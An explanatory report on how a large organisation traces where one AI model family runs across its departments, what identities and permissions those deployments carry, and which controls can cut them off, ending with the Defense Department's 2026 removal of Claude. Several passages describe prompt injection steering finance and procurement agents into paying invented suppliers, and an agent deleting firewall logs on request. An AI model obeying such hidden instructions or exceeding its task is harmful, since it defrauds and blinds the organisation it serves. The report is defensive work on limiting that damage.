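# Why a large organisation cannot quickly say where one AI model family holds power across its departments

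## What the question asks, and how one model family enters six departments

Companies and public bodies now use large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, in many departments. Most of these models come from a handful of developers. A model family is the set of models that one developer releases under one name, in several versions and sizes, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini. When someone reports a flaw in a family, every organisation that uses it has to work out where the flaw affects it and what to limit or switch off.

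Suppose such a report comes out, and the chief executive of a large company asks where the company uses the model family and what the models can do there. Staff in security, finance, support, engineering, procurement and legal may each know part of the answer, but probably nobody knows all of it, partly because the question has four parts: where the model is present, which version runs in each place, which identity it acts under, and what authority it has.

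### Four questions in one

An organisation can usually find out easily whether it uses a model family at all, and the answer is usually yes. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* reports that Nudge Security, which sells software for tracking the online services employees use, found OpenAI in 96.9% of the customer organisations it observed and Anthropic in 94.5%. The useful answer is a list of deployments. A deployment is one place where a model is used for a task, with its own settings, data and permissions, and a single company may have hundreds for the same family.

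Knowing the version matters because a flaw may affect one release but not another. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum contents of an AI bill of materials (AI-BOM), a machine-readable list of the models, data and software that make up an AI system. For each model, the list should give a name, a producer, a version and a hash, which is a short code computed from the model's file that changes if the file changes. The guidance is voluntary, and where a producer supplies no version, whoever compiles the list is told to mark it as unknown. A customer who uses a model over the internet never holds the file, so cannot compute its hash. Even an accurate list can go out of date quickly. A program's ordinary software libraries stay fixed once a developer has built it, as VentureBeat points out, but the program may fetch its model each time it runs.

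A deployment's identity is the account it acts under. Identity matters most for agents, which are deployments where the model chooses steps and carries them out through other software. An agent may have its own account, share a service account with other programs, or use an employee's. Michael Scott, security chief at the data company Immuta, says in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* (2026) that identity is the first thing he wants to know about any agent.

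Nudge Security found that agents often run on an employee's API key (a secret string that lets a program into a service) or OAuth grant (a permission that lets one online service act in another on a user's behalf until someone revokes it). An employee creates an OAuth grant by clicking "allow" when an AI tool asks to read their email or files. The logs then record the agent's actions under the employee's name, so an investigator cannot easily separate what the person did from what the agent did. Two people can also launch the same agent and give it quite different access, since each brings their own permissions. Some of those permissions may have nothing to do with the task. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) describes agents inheriting privileges that an employee had accumulated over years.

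Authority is what a deployment can do without further approval: read, change, send, approve, pay or deploy. It is easy to confuse with identity because in practice one often determines the other. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats identification (telling an agent from a human user), authorization (managing its rights) and delegation (linking it to the person it acts for) as separate problems. A company can solve one of these and still fail at the others, for instance by giving every agent its own account but giving every account far too much access.

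An example shows why presence tells the chief executive so little about authority. A lawyer pastes a supplier's contract into a chat window and asks for a summary. Two floors down, an agent in the finance department reads incoming invoices, matches them to orders and releases payments. Both run the same version of the same model, so on a list of where the company uses the family they are two identical lines. Now suppose the supplier's documents contain hidden text with instructions for the model. In the chat window the likely damage is a misleading summary, which the lawyer may or may not catch. In the finance department it could be a payment to the wrong account. (The chat window would move up the list if it could also search the lawyer's mailbox, since reading is a form of authority too.)

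Six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe a similar hypothetical in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and can then modify contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted account did everything. In another of the agencies' examples, an agent that installs software patches has broad write access to company devices. Someone outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. A register that listed this agent under "installs patches" would describe its purpose correctly but would not show that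 its write access also lets it delete firewall logs.

The authority organisations give AI also tends to grow. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, covered in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, 70% said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier.

Some practitioners doubt that a company should try to answer all this before acting. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, which sells software for containing intrusions, told Help Net Security that he would start with the agent that can reach data the company must not lose, rather than with a complete inventory. He would write down the three or four things that agent needs to do and block everything else. This is sensible advice in ordinary times, and it would reduce the harm from a flaw in any model. It helps less on the morning of the report, when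 the company has to know which of its agents run on the affected family. The agent with the most dangerous access may also be one that nobody has recorded.

### The six routes

A route is the way a model came into the organisation. Different departments bring models in by different routes, and each department tends to keep records only of its own.

A direct contract with the developer is the best-documented route. Procurement and IT usually sign it, and legal reviews the terms. It may cover chat accounts for all staff or let the company's own programs send requests to the model.

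Engineering teams often access models through a cloud platform instead. Services such as Amazon Bedrock offer models from several developers alongside the computing and storage that the company already rents. An engineer may not need a new contract to start using a model, and the cost appears as a line on the cloud bill.

Any department can bring in a model by buying software that has one built in, known as an embedded model. The supplier often does not tell the customer which model it is. The department typically chose the software for some other reason, perhaps years before the supplier added AI features.

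Coding tools are used mostly by engineering. They let a model read and change source code and run commands on the developer's machine. Developers sometimes install these tools on their own, and many of the tools let users switch model families between tasks, so knowing which tool a team uses isn't enough to tell which model family it uses.

Project trackers, customer databases and automation services now let employees build agents without writing code. Help Net Security notes that a sales manager who builds one inside the customer database gives it access to whatever the manager can reach. The agent runs on the supplier's platform, so the security software on the company's laptops does not detect it.

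Contractors bring models with them. An outside law firm may use one to review the company's contracts, and an outsourced call centre may use one to answer customers. The department that hired the contractor let the model in, whether or not it knew, and the company may have no technical record of the model.

Claude can reach six departments just by being embedded in other companies' products. Legal staff can use it to edit documents in Word, where Microsoft has it on by default outside the EU, the UK and the EFTA countries. Finance staff can select it in Excel once an administrator has enabled Anthropic, according to Microsoft. Finance and procurement may also use it through SAP, which supplies many large companies with their accounting and purchasing software. Forrester's *SAP Sapphire 2026* names Claude as the primary reasoning model of SAP's AI platform. Support teams may use it in Salesforce's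 agent platform, Agentforce, for which Salesforce (2025) calls Claude a foundational model. Engineers can use it in Build Agent, ServiceNow's tool for building business applications, where Anthropic says Claude is the default model. Claude is also the default model in Slack, according to Salesforce, and the security team may well be using Slack to discuss the flaw.

In several of these cases, nobody at the customer had to decide anything. In December 2025, Microsoft announced that it would turn on Anthropic's models by default for many customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office programs. It had made Anthropic a subprocessor, a company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025) reported the change and criticised the lack of detail in the audit records when Copilot's Researcher agent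 used Anthropic's models. In June 2026, OpenAI became a subprocessor as well. Microsoft previously ran OpenAI's models on its own servers, but some Copilot requests can now go to servers that OpenAI operates (Berry, 2026). Two companies can therefore be running the GPT family within one product.

One route can also run inside another. According to Salesforce, RBC Wealth Management and the security company CrowdStrike use Claude through Amazon Bedrock inside Salesforce's Agentforce. That puts three suppliers between the model and the person using it, and a customer's purchasing records might list only Salesforce.

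Each route has its own control points, where someone can cut off access to the model or the model's access to something else. A restriction is any limit someone places on a deployment at a control point, from removing one permission to switching the model off. Control points do not always work as an administrator would expect. Microsoft, for example, has one setting for Claude in Copilot's Word, Excel and PowerPoint features and a separate one for Anthropic as a subprocessor, and changing the first does not change the second.

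### What a flaw in a model can be

In ordinary software, a vulnerability is usually a mistake in the code. The supplier corrects it and the customer installs an update. People use the same word for at least three different problems with AI models, and only one of them is a problem with the model family itself.

That one is a failure of the model's own behaviour. A model may follow instructions that an outsider has hidden in a document, an email or a web page, which security researchers call prompt injection. Or someone may word requests in a way that gets past the safeguards its developer trained into it. Agents built on the model have both weaknesses, and they can also act on the result.

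The fault may instead lie in the software around the model, which includes the tools it calls, the connectors that fetch its data, and the program that passes messages between them. It may also lie in the file that holds the model. VentureBeat describes how pickle, a common file format, can carry executable code, so a program that loads a tampered model may run an attacker's commands before the model processes any text. These flaws often have a conventional fix, and they may affect one supplier's product without affecting any other deployment of the model family.

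When a credential is stolen, the model still works as intended, but an attacker has the key or token that a deployment uses and can act in its place. Drift, an AI chat tool, held OAuth tokens that gave it access to its customers' Salesforce systems. In 2025, attackers stole those tokens and copied data from hundreds of companies, according to Help Net Security. The remedy is to revoke the credential, whichever model the tool uses.

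The company should establish early which of these problems it has. If the report concerns a connector or a stolen token, shutting down the whole model family would be expensive and mostly pointless. If it concerns the model's behaviour, every deployment of the affected versions may need to be shut down, because there is often no patch the customer can install.

There are two reasons for that. First, the developer or a cloud company usually runs the model on its own servers, so only they can change it. If the model is embedded in other software, the customer may also have to wait for that software's supplier to move to a corrected version. Second, a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training, so there is no line of code to correct. The developer can train the model further or add filters, but neither guarantees that the behaviour is gone.

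Prompt injection is the clearest case. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* with an older attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Developers solved the older problem by sending the command and the text separately, so the database can never run the text. They can't do this with a language model, because it receives its instructions and the document as one stream of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token from everything so far. Developers can make attacks harder by training the model to give priority to instructions from the right source, or by marking which part of the input is the document. Blocking known phrases does little, since an attacker can keep rewording the request. David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully fix the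 problem, and advises organisations to limit the damage a successful attack can do.

He cites a simple rule for this, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, the company's finance agent would lose the power to pay as soon as it opened a supplier's invoice. That would be safe, but would remove most of the reason for having the agent. A restriction that looks obvious to the security team may therefore look very different to finance, and the company needs to know what authority each deployment has before it can choose a restriction.

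### The evidence available

Nobody has published a controlled study of how long a large organisation takes to answer the chief executive's question, so the evidence is indirect. A few detailed cases from 2025 and 2026 involve organisations that had to find or remove a model or AI tool at short notice. The largest is the US Defense Department's removal of Claude. Surveys of security staff are plentiful, but many come from companies that sell a remedy, and they record what respondents believe about their own systems. Measurements inside company networks don't depend on respondents' beliefs, but they cover only the measuring firm's customers and what its software can detect. Auditors have independently checked how complete some of the registers of AI systems that public bodies must keep are. Researchers have also tested whether software can find the models in a system, whether an outsider can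 tell which model produced an answer, and whether a flaw in one model also appears in related models.

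## Tracing a model from contract to permission, and where it can be cut off

A hypothetical manufacturer has 20,000 staff and about 60 deployments of Claude. After someone reports a flaw in how Claude models behave, the manufacturer has to find every deployment and decide what to do about each one. Most only summarise or draft text. Six, each in a different department, can do more harm, and each has left different records.

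### Six deployments in one company

The security team has a tool that reads alerts from laptops and servers and can disconnect a machine from the network. The team's engineers built it on Amazon Bedrock, so purchasing has no contract or invoice from Anthropic for it. The model's name appears in the cloud log with each call. The tool shares a service account with two older scripts. When that account disconnects a machine, nobody can tell from the log whether the model or one of the scripts triggered it.

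Finance has an agent that matches invoices to orders and releases payments of up to €10,000. It reaches Claude through Claude Platform on AWS. The name makes it easy to confuse with Bedrock, but it is a separate service that Anthropic runs and Amazon Web Services (AWS) bills for. AWS advertises that customers need no separate invoice or vendor contract, so purchasing may hold no record of this deployment with Anthropic's name on it. The only paper trail is a line on the AWS invoice. The agent has its own account in the accounting system, so finance can restrict it without affecting anyone else.

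The manufacturer's support department bought a help-desk product that answers customers and issues refunds. Nobody at the manufacturer chose the model. An annex to the contract lists Anthropic among the supplier's subprocessors but doesn't link it to any particular feature. The product issues refunds through an integration account that the manufacturer set up years ago, before the product had any AI.

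Engineering uses the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, which acts under the developer's account. When a developer accepts a change, a program called a deployment pipeline tests it and puts it live, using an account of its own. Copilot's settings show which models developers may choose. They don't show where developers have written calls to Claude into the manufacturer's own programs, and for that someone has to search the source code. Checkmarx's *The AI Inventory Gap* lists models, prompts and agent frameworks among the things that teams scatter across their code without tracking them. (Checkmarx sells software that finds them.)

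In procurement, a buyer built an agent inside the purchasing platform to compare quotes and raise orders. She gave it access to her mailbox and shared files through an OAuth grant. The grant shows that the platform can read her mail, but someone has to check the platform's list of subprocessors to find out which model processes it. Inside the platform, the agent can do whatever she can, including adding suppliers.

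The lawyers review contracts in Word with Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft's subprocessor list and the administrator's settings show which model Copilot uses. The model acts under each lawyer's account, so it can't pay anyone or deploy anything, but it can read whatever that lawyer can open.

| Deployment | Record that reveals the model | Identity | Most direct cut | What the cut misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
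| Security tool that isolates machines | Cloud log | Service account shared with two scripts | A rule across all AWS accounts that denies Claude models | Calls through Bedrock's newer endpoint, if the rule names only the older one |
| Finance agent that releases payments | AWS invoice | Its own account | Remove the payment role in the accounting system | Payments already in the queue; any other role the account has |
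| Help-desk product that issues refunds | Contract annex | Integration account set up for the supplier | Remove the refund permission from that account | Replies to customers, which Claude still writes |
| Coding assistant that changes and deploys code | Source code and the tool's settings | The developer's account, then the pipeline's | Disable Claude models in Copilot's settings | Developers' private subscriptions; Claude calls inside the company's own programs |
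| Procurement agent in a supplier's platform | OAuth grant, then the platform's subprocessor list | The buyer's account | Disable the agent in the platform | Copies that other buyers have made; the OAuth grant, which stays valid |
| Contract review in an office suite | Microsoft's subprocessor list | Each lawyer's account | Switch off Anthropic in the Microsoft 365 admin centre | The outside law firm's own use of Claude |

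Some of these cuts remove the model, while others remove only its permissions. Support can only remove permissions, because the supplier chooses the model in the help-desk product. That may be the better option anyway, since the product can still answer questions about delivery times without the refund permission, and a person can approve the refunds.

### Why the records do not join

To trace the finance agent from the contract to the payment, someone has to consult four systems. Purchasing has an agreement with AWS. The cloud records have a workspace number and a model name, such as claude-sonnet-4-6. The identity system has an account, perhaps "svc-ap-match-02". The accounting system has a role that lets this account release payments up to the limit. Each record is correct, but the purchasing record has no account name, the identity record has no model name, and the accounting system lists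 neither the AI supplier nor the model. The four systems have no common key, so in practice linking their records depends on an engineer who remembers building the agent and may have since left the organisation.

Resale through cloud platforms widens the gap between purchasing and the cloud records. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes three ways to use Claude inside AWS: Claude Platform on AWS and two versions of Bedrock, one of which Anthropic calls legacy. Each has its own web address and request format. AWS runs the models in both versions of Bedrock, while Anthropic runs them in Claude Platform on AWS, outside Amazon's systems. According to CloudZero, a cloud-cost company, Claude in Bedrock appears on the bill as per-token charges, while the Anthropic-run service appears as AWS Marketplace units. Someone searching the bill for only one of these would miss the other.

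A direct contract doesn't help either. When a company signs up for Claude Platform on AWS, it gets a new Anthropic organisation, separate from any it already has. If the manufacturer also bought chat accounts from Anthropic, the administrator of those accounts could use Anthropic's console to see every user and key in the organisation that holds them, but would not see the finance agent.

Even the model's name differs between platforms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1:0 on Bedrock and claude-sonnet-4-5 on Claude Platform on AWS. Microsoft also uses the short name and puts the date in a separate column. A search for the full Bedrock name would find only the Bedrock deployments.

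A name can also stay the same while the model behind it changes. Engineers call such a name an alias. When the supplier points it at a newer release, the customer's program uses that release without any change to its code. This is convenient, but it makes it harder to establish later which version ran on a given day. For this reason, Checkmarx counts unpinned versions, where a program doesn't specify an exact release, among the main risks.

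With automatic model routing, the model can change with each request. Microsoft offers a router in Foundry, its cloud platform for AI models. Developers deploy the router as if it were a single model. It is itself a small trained model that estimates how well each available model would handle a given prompt. By default, it then picks the cheapest model whose expected quality is within about 1% to 2% of the best. If that model is unavailable, the router sends the request to another. The pool has included models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, so consecutive requests from one program may go to different families.

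The pool also changes. Microsoft adds models to the router's current version, labelled 2025-11-18, without changing the label. InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026) describes a refresh in August 2026 that added Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 models and removed four older models. Teams on the default settings received the new pool without redeploying, but teams that had chosen their own subset of models did not receive it. Microsoft has since listed Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as well.

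Unlike most of the other model families, Claude must be deployed separately in the router's Foundry account before the router can send requests to it. This makes accidental use less likely, but if one team deploys Claude for its own project, another team's router in the same account may also be able to use it. Each response includes the name of the model that produced it, so a company can work out afterwards where its requests went if its programs kept the responses.

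When an agent uses an employee's account, the link between the deployment and the identity is broken. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey covered by ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents*, 31% of organisations let agents operate under human identities and 43% used shared service accounts. In the case of the buyer's agent, the identity system correctly lists her as a buyer, and buyers routinely raise orders. Help Net Security notes that an agent may keep its access after the employee moves to another department.

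A company can create the missing key itself by requiring labels. AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site, describes an organisation-wide rule for Bedrock under which teams must create a profile for each application and tag it with a cost centre, project, team and environment. Calls then carry a label that finance and engineering both recognise. However, the rule blocks every team that hasn't created its profile in time, so a company would not want to introduce it during an incident. It also covers only Bedrock, so the finance agent, the help-desk product and the lawyers' Copilot would remain unlabelled.

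### Reachable authority

Suppose the manufacturer has managed to join the records for its finance agent and knows which account it uses. It still has to work out what the agent could do if the model followed an attacker's instructions. Reachable authority is the union of the permissions of every identity the model acts under, less the limits enforced from outside it. If the model can act under n identities with permissions P₁ to Pₙ, and L is everything that outside limits prevent, then:

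Reachable authority = (P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ) − L

The union matters because permissions that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. Most finance departments don't let the same person add suppliers and pay them, since that person could invent a supplier and send it money. The manufacturer follows this rule for its staff. Its procurement agent can add suppliers and its finance agent can pay them, but neither can do both.

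Then, to save time, someone connects the two agents so that the finance agent can ask the procurement agent to correct a supplier's details when an invoice doesn't match. A hidden instruction in an invoice could now lead the finance agent to request a new supplier, wait for the procurement agent to add it, and pay it. A review of accounts one at a time would find nothing wrong, because no single account can both add a supplier and pay it.

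When agents call other agents, the list of identities has to include every agent further down the chain. Some of these calls are hard to spot in the code. Bedrock's agents call models internally, according to AWS re:Post, so a program can depend on a model without calling one directly. The coding assistant never holds the pipeline's password, but if the pipeline deploys whatever reaches the main branch, the assistant can change what runs in production. The pipeline's account belongs in the union because the assistant can cause it to act.

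A limit belongs in L only if something other than the model enforces it. The €10,000 ceiling counts because the accounting system rejects larger payments regardless of the model's output. An instruction to the agent never to pay new suppliers doesn't count, because a model with the reported flaw may ignore it. A check by a second agent counts for little if that agent also runs on Claude, since the same hidden text might work on both. A rule that a person must approve each change before the pipeline deploys it does count, but it is weaker than the payment ceiling because a tired reviewer may approve a bad change.

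Outside limits may also allow more than they appear to. The manufacturer's ceiling applies to each payment, so without a daily cap, forty payments of €9,900 could go through in one day, for a total of €396,000. Finance could add a daily cap in the accounting system without knowing anything about the model.

This definition gives an upper bound, because an attacker may not manage to steer both agents and many combinations of permissions would not help one. It is still the right starting point when the flaw is in the model's behaviour, because the company then has little basis for assuming which of the available actions the model would refuse.

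### How small gaps add up

Tracing a deployment from end to end takes five links: supplier to deployment, deployment to model version, deployment to identity, identity to permissions, and permissions to control point. If the manufacturer has recorded each link for 90% of its deployments, and gaps in different links are independent, then all five links are on record for 0.9⁵, or 59%, of deployments. About 35 of the 60 deployments would be traceable.

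That independence assumption is probably wrong, because a deployment that is missing one link tends to be missing others. A deployment that went through a formal review may have all five links on record, while an agent that a buyer built in an afternoon may have none. If all the gaps fell on the same deployments, 90% would be traceable, and if no deployment had more than one gap, only 50% would be. The true figure could be anywhere in that range, so the 59% only illustrates how far the traceable share can fall when each link is on record for 90% of deployments.

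Suppose a search has a 95% chance of finding each of the 60 deployments, independently of the others. The chance of finding all of them is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, and on average the search misses three. For a 95% chance of a complete list, it would need about a 99.9% chance of finding each one.

The misses are likely to cluster here too. If the search doesn't cover the purchasing platform, it will miss every agent that buyers have built there. Clustering raises the chance of a complete list above 4.6%, but the average number missed is still three, so a search that fails tends to miss several agents at once. Nobody will know at the time which agents are missing or whether one of them can release payments. This is a good reason to value controls that work on deployments nobody has found.

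### What cloud platforms let a customer block

AWS has the most useful control of this kind. It once required customers to enable each Bedrock model before using it, but now makes models available by default, according to its *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock*. To restrict them, an administrator writes a service control policy, a rule that applies to many of the company's AWS accounts at once. A single rule can deny a whole model family, including future releases, by using an asterisk in the model's name. AWS says the rule takes effect as soon as an administrator attaches it. The security team's tool would then lose access to Claude, even if the administrator didn't know the tool existed.

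The rule has several gaps. For example, AWS doesn't apply these policies to the management account at the top of the organisation, so any program running there would continue.

A larger gap comes from Bedrock's newer endpoint, the address to which programs send their requests. Amazon's published example denies all actions that begin with "bedrock:", but AWS's reference lists separate permissions for the newer endpoint, which begin with "bedrock-mantle:". In *Investigating the Cause of access_denied Errors with GPT-5.6 on Amazon Bedrock*, the Japanese cloud company Classmethod blocked access to GPT-5.6 and sent requests through both endpoints. AWS refused one request for lack of a "bedrock:" permission and the other for lack of a "bedrock-mantle:" permission. According to CloudZero, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models run on the newer service, and Opus 4.6 and earlier run on the older one. A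 rule copied from Amazon's example would therefore probably block the older Claude models but not the newer ones.

The same rule wouldn't affect the finance agent, because permissions for Claude Platform on AWS begin with "aws-external-anthropic:". An administrator who wants to block Claude throughout AWS has to write rules for all three sets of permissions.

A model family is also harder to cut off if it includes open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. AWS re:Post's *Implementing DeepSeek AI model restrictions across your AWS organization* warns that the policies it describes don't cover DeepSeek models that customers have imported or run on rented virtual machines. The manufacturer doesn't have this problem with Claude, because Anthropic doesn't release its files, but it would with GPT, because OpenAI has released the weights of gpt-oss-120b.

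Google Cloud's *Control access to Model Garden models* explains that everyone with access to its AI platform can use every model in the catalogue unless an administrator sets a policy. The administrator can deny individual models but not everything from one publisher, so blocking a family with a dozen versions takes at least a dozen entries, and each new version has to be added. Alternatively, the administrator can list the models the company wants to keep and block the rest. Neither approach covers models in the platform's separate Model Registry. A project can also be set to override the policies above it, so a family that head office has blocked may still be available there.

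On Microsoft's cloud, Azure, an administrator can restrict models by publisher or by exact model. Microsoft's *Control model deployment with custom policies (classic)* shows how to restrict by version too, which would help if the flaw affected only one release. But the policy can block a deployment only when someone creates or updates it, not each time a program calls the model. Microsoft's *Azure Policy definitions deny effect* explains that Azure marks existing resources that break a new rule as non-compliant but doesn't remove them. So a Claude deployment from last year would keep answering requests until someone deleted it.

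The list of non-compliant deployments shows where the family is present, but Microsoft tells administrators to wait up to 24 hours for these compliance results, and at least 15 minutes for a new policy to take effect. For the router, Microsoft applies the policy when someone creates the deployment and rejects the request if it includes a blocked model. A team whose router is already running can remove Claude from its chosen subset, which InfoQ says takes up to five minutes.

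### Switches in office suites and coding tools

For the lawyers' contract review, Microsoft lets a global administrator use a single setting to disable Anthropic as a subprocessor for the whole company. Users then can't choose Anthropic's models, and some features disappear. Since spring 2026, Microsoft has also planned to let administrators make an outside provider's models available only to chosen users or groups, so the manufacturer could keep Claude for marketing and remove it from legal.

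The switch is less simple in Europe because Claude in Word, Excel and PowerPoint has a separate setting. According to a Microsoft notice reproduced in itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, Microsoft would turn this setting on from 4 May 2026 where the main switch was off, unless the customer objected. Microsoft's page on the setting now says that Anthropic models are unavailable unless the customer has enabled Anthropic as a subprocessor. These accounts are hard to reconcile, so an administrator who left the main switch off and assumed that Claude was absent would be wise to check in Excel.

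A flaw in GPT would be harder to contain with such a switch. Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* describes a setting for models that OpenAI operates, on by default from 24 July 2026. Turning it off would stop requests going to OpenAI's servers, but Copilot could still use the GPT models that Microsoft runs itself. The setting restricts who processes the data, while the manufacturer would need one that restricts which models Copilot can use.

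GitHub Copilot suits this purpose better because it has a switch for each model. However, GitHub's *Global model policy generally available* (2026) describes a default policy that took effect between 26 August and 1 September. Under it, new models and any that administrators had never configured become available to developers unless the company changes the default. The policy excludes open-weight models and those that GitHub's data-retention agreement doesn't cover, and it keeps any explicit choice an administrator has made. So if the manufacturer disables the five Claude models on its list today, they stay off, but the next Claude release may be on by default.

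Large companies often divide their developers into several organisations within one GitHub account. If a developer belongs to more than one and their policies differ, GitHub usually applies the least restrictive. A developer whose payments organisation has blocked Claude could keep it because she also belongs to a research organisation that still allows it. An administrator can avoid this by setting the policy for the whole enterprise. GitHub (2026) has also introduced rules, still in preview, that allow a model only for selected organisations.

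Copilot's policies generally apply only to people using the company's plan, and some don't apply everywhere Copilot runs. The app and the command-line tool have their own policies, so an administrator may have to change several settings. None of these settings affects a developer who pays for Claude personally and pastes in the company's code.

A gateway can cover some of what these switches miss. It is a server that a company places between its own programs and the models they call. Each request passes through it, so the company can log the model's name, the program and the team in one place, and can start refusing requests for a given family at any time. For programs the company has built itself, this is probably the best control point available, because it acts on each request, whichever cloud supplies the model.

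But the gateway covers only the traffic routed through it. The help-desk supplier, the purchasing platform and Microsoft all call Claude from their own servers. OAuth connections also move data directly between cloud services, and Nudge Security's findings, reported by Help Net Security, show that this traffic bypasses AI gateways. A gateway would cover two of the manufacturer's six deployments, the security tool and the finance agent, and only if their builders had used it.

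### Keys, tokens and sessions already running

The company can also leave the model alone and disable its identity by revoking the key or token that the deployment uses. This may not take effect immediately, and the delay depends on the type of credential.

The finance agent's program may use a short-term key for Claude Platform on AWS, which lasts up to 12 hours. According to Anthropic's documentation, whoever uses the key also needs a specific AWS permission, so the manufacturer should be able to stop the key from working before it expires by removing that permission. A program that signs its requests with ordinary AWS credentials doesn't need the permission, so the administrator has to block those requests separately. Disabling keys in the console that comes with a direct Anthropic contract wouldn't stop the agent, because the two services don't share keys.

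The procurement agent connects to the buyer's mailbox through Microsoft's identity service, Entra. When she clicked "allow", Entra issued the platform two tokens. The access token opens the mailbox and, according to Microsoft, lasts one hour by default. The refresh token lets the platform obtain a new access token when the old one expires. If an administrator revokes the grant, the platform can't renew its access, but an access token it already holds may work for the rest of the hour, in which time an agent can read a lot of email.

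Microsoft has a faster method, in which applications check for events such as a revoked account instead of waiting for the token to expire. Microsoft says these applications' tokens can last up to 28 hours because the application should reject them as soon as such an event occurs. Tokens for other applications keep the one-hour default. In Power Platform, where employees build automations and agents, Microsoft supports the faster method only for Dataverse, the platform's database.

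Many applications also issue their own session token after the employee signs in. Microsoft distinguishes this token from the identity service's, and revoking one doesn't necessarily end the other. An agent may therefore stay signed in to the purchasing platform after IT has disabled the buyer's account. Some organisations can revoke an agent's credentials immediately but need longer to end its session, according to Help Net Security's coverage of a survey by Delinea, which sells identity software.

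The effect of cutting off an agent depends on where it is in its work. An agent repeatedly requests the next step from the model and carries it out. If an AWS policy starts denying access to Claude, the next request fails and the agent stops. If it has released a payment but not yet marked the invoice as paid, a person who takes over could pay it twice. The effects of its earlier actions continue after it stops. Queued payments go out with the next payment run, an isolated laptop stays isolated until someone reconnects it, and the pipeline finishes deploying the code.

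For the finance agent, it therefore makes sense to remove the payment role first and the model second. The accounting system would then refuse new payments while the agent was still running, and finance could hold the queue and check its contents. For the security tool, the manufacturer may prefer to block the model and leave the service account alone, because the two older scripts also use that account.

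## Removing Claude from the US Defense Department, February to October 2026

In 2026 the US Defense Department took about seven months to remove Anthropic's products from its systems. This is the best-documented attempt to find and remove one model family from a very large organisation. The department acted because of a dispute with Anthropic over contract terms, not because of a technical flaw.

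The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and argued that the law already prohibited the uses that worried Anthropic, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI isn't reliable enough for such weapons, R&D World reported. The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a legal label that lets the government exclude a supplier, and Anthropic sued.

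By then the military relied heavily on Claude. Anthropic had announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times. Staff used Claude to query large datasets, and developers wrote software with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Claude also ran inside Maven Smart System, which the military uses to organise intelligence and which is made by the defence technology company Palantir.

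### A deadline that moved

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the ban in a social media post on 27 February and gave the department six months to comply. CBS News obtained the first memo carrying out the ban. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes the later orders, and the BBC reported the department's statement that it had finished.

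| Date in 2026 | Days since the announcement | Step | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 0 | Hegseth announces the ban | 27 August |
| 6 March | 7 | Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, orders removal within 180 days | 2 September |
| 2 April | 34 | Davies issues a nearly identical memo, which restarts the 180 days | 29 September |
| 21 May | 83 | The Air Force issues its own order | 29 September |
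| 9 July | 132 | The Air Force Research Laboratory asks its contractors to report all use of Anthropic by 1 August | 1 September for those contractors |
| 5 October | 220 | The department states that it has ceased using Anthropic's products | Passed six days earlier |

In her second memo, Davies no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk. A week earlier, a California judge had temporarily blocked one of the department's two designations, which may explain the change.

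Passing the order down took much of the time. The Air Force issued its version, which was less than a page long, seven weeks after Davies's second memo. The research laboratory sent its notice in July, after 98 of the 180 days had passed, although it had told some contractors earlier. The notice gave contractors 23 days to find every use of Anthropic and another month to remove it. The laboratory set its deadline four weeks before the department's to leave time for paperwork and contract changes.

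The department made its October statement in reply to a question from the BBC, whose sources had said Claude was still widely used. The sources, who included former defence officials and contractors, said the military had used Claude as recently as the week before, in intelligence work and in operations against Iran. That week began the day before the deadline, so the sources and the department could both be right. The department gave MeriTalk the same one-line statement for *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Neither outlet reports how the department had checked.

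### Deciding what counted as use

Before contractors could look for Claude, they had to know which uses the ban covered, and its scope kept changing. Hegseth first announced a ban on any commercial activity with Anthropic by anyone who did business with the military. Soon afterwards, lawyers at Polsinelli, writing in the National Law Review, advised contractors to list their use of Anthropic in federal contracts, subcontracts and commercial work. They also pointed out that no binding order yet required anyone to stop.

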